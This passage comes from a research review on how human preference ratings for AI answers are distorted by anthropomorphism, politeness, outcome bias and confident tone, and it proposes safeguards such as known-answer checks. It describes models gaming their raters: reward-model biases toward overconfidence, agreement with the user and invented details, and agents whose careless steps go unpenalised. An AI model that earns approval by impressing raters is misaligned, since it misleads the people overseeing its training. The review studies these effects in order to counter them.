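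Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate and caught more of its errors, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographics. But a favourable attitude is different from seeing a mind, since someone may distrust an AI because they think it has intentions. Participants also checked one suggestion at a time, so a general attitude towards AI could affect their answers. That effect should cancel out when people compare two AI answers.

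*Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) examined how people respond to language models that use different varieties of English. The researchers expected that people with a stronger general tendency to see human qualities in things would rely on the models more and perceive them more favourably, but found neither effect. Similarly, the mock jurors' general beliefs about AI minds barely predicted how much they blamed a particular AI. For preference labels, it would make more sense to measure how much mind raters see in each answer than to measure their general tendency.

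Researchers already have most of the methods needed for such a study. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 students saw pairs of answers, one by an AI and one by a real user of a discussion platform, without knowing which was which. They judged separately which answer looked more human and which they preferred. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six people compared pairs of answers to coding requests on several qualities, including anthropomorphism. But they were told to ignore correctness, so their choices cannot show whether anthropomorphism led them to accept wrong answers.

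A study of accuracy would use pairs of answers in which one is known to be correct, and make the wrong answer sound more thoughtful in half of the pairs. One group of raters would choose the better answer. A separate group would judge which answer seemed to come from something that understood more, and which from something that felt more. Using two groups would prevent people from seeing more mind in an answer because they had just chosen it. With about 170 independent labels for each version, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect as large as the fall from 60% to 45% in our example.

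### When the system asks for its own rating

Some ratings come from ordinary users instead of paid raters, such as when a chatbot asks at the end of a conversation whether its answer helped. People usually rate someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them than when a third party does. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether people extend this courtesy to machines.

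In the best-known version of the experiment, a computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own performance as a tutor. Participants then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. Each group had only ten people.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people in the Netherlands, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. (CASA, or "computers are social actors", is the theory that people automatically treat computers as they treat one another.) Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. Participants may also have assumed that the two computers were connected and been polite to both, or the original result may have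 been a fluke in a very small sample. An earlier experiment, *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, also found no politeness among 25 people who used handheld devices, as they gave fewer positive comments and more negative ones when the device was present.

Heyselaar cites a 2003 study that found no social response of this kind to a text chatbot, but nobody appears to have repeated the politeness experiment with a modern one. The results for desktop computers may not apply to chatbots, because the computer in the original experiment did not use the word "I" or mention emotions, and chatbots routinely do. In a simple new test, half the participants would answer a question from the chatbot after a conversation with it, and the other half would have the same conversation but answer the question on a separate survey page.

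If users are polite to chatbots, satisfaction scores will be too high when the chatbot itself asks for them. Labels from side-by-side comparisons should not have this bias, since neither answer includes a request for approval. The risk is greatest when a company compares two products and only one of them asks for its own rating.

### One rating for a whole night's work

Preference labels work best when raters can read both answers in full. But a coding agent may run hundreds of commands overnight, and the engineer who compares two runs in the morning may read little more than the closing summaries. If one summary describes how carefully the agent considered the customer's needs, the engineer could see a mind in those few sentences and rate the whole run on that impression.

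A choice between two runs gives at most one bit of information about all the steps in both. An engineer who prefers a run that ended well also rewards any careless step in it, such as deleting a file without checking it first. The engineer may have missed that step, or judged it less harshly because of outcome bias. Over many runs, a careless habit should cause some visible damage, and those runs should lose some comparisons. But if the habit destroys something valuable in only one run out of 200, raters have no obvious reason to penalise it in the other 199.

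There is little direct evidence on how people rate long agent runs. The three tasks that Morabito and colleagues set only roughly approximate such runs. People worked with a model over many messages to produce an image, a job application message and some comic acronyms. Changes in their opinion of the model were almost unrelated to the quality of what they produced, but were related to whether the model met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. GPT-5 scored most of the work, so errors in its scores could have hidden a weak relationship. Still, a general rating at the end of a long session seems a poor measure of how well the work went.

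An overall result is a poor guide to what should change. In Parakh and Feigh's naval game, players who saw only the result of the whole game often changed the wrong part of their strategy.

### Blinding, known answers and smaller steps

Hiding who or what wrote each answer is the obvious way to reduce source bias, and Haverals and Martin's results suggest that it makes a real difference. It is easy to do when a developer already controls what raters see. But raters can still guess the source from the style, and even when they can't, they may prefer a wrong answer that sounds more confident than a correct one.

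Developers could also rewrite both answers in the same neutral tone before anyone rates them, or change the model itself. Cheng and colleagues trained a model to sound less human-like without reducing its performance, and people preferred its answers. But removing every sign of confidence would be a mistake, because users need to know when a model is unsure. Raters should reward confidence when the answer is right and caution when the evidence is weak, which requires them to know which answers are right.

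Checks against known answers therefore detect the problem better. A developer can mix in pairs with an established correct answer and see how often raters choose it, particularly when the wrong answer is more fluent or assertive. An ordinary attention check is not enough. Hosking and colleagues planted answers written for a different request, and raters scored them lower than the matching answer more than 97% of the time. The raters were clearly paying attention, but they still missed factual errors. They also marked the planted answers as less factual, although an irrelevant answer can be true, which suggests that a bad overall impression affected how they judged specific errors.

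Asking raters to explain their choices is unlikely to expose this distortion. In the analysis by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, the reasons people gave matched the qualities they perceived in an answer more closely than they matched its measurable features. A rater who chooses the assertive answer may sincerely say that it was more accurate. Checking ratings against known answers avoids this problem, but only some tasks have known answers, and raters who do well on those tasks may not do well on others. For example, a rater who can spot a false date may still accept a bad plan for a database.

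For long tasks, raters could judge individual steps. For example, they could see a command that deletes a folder, what information the agent had when it issued the command, and whether it had made a backup, but not how the task ended. Hiding the ending would remove outcome bias, and leaving out the agent's commentary would remove many signs of a mind. However, raters might misjudge some steps without the wider context, and a series of individually reasonable steps can still fail.

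Step ratings are also expensive, and the extra work can itself bias the ratings. When Beck and colleagues required participants to supply the correct figure for each error they flagged, participants accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions. Paying them for accuracy had no consistent effect. A developer that wants raters to report careless steps should make reporting a step as quick as approving it, and ask someone else to write the correction.

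Correcting the reward model for one cue at a time may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists several biases found in reward models, including preferences for overconfidence, agreement with the user and invented supporting details. It argues that removing one bias redirects training toward the others. If a developer penalises long answers, for example, the model may learn to earn high scores by sounding more certain. After each correction, the developer would need to test the new model on questions with known answers to see whether it had become more accurate or was only impressing raters in a different way.
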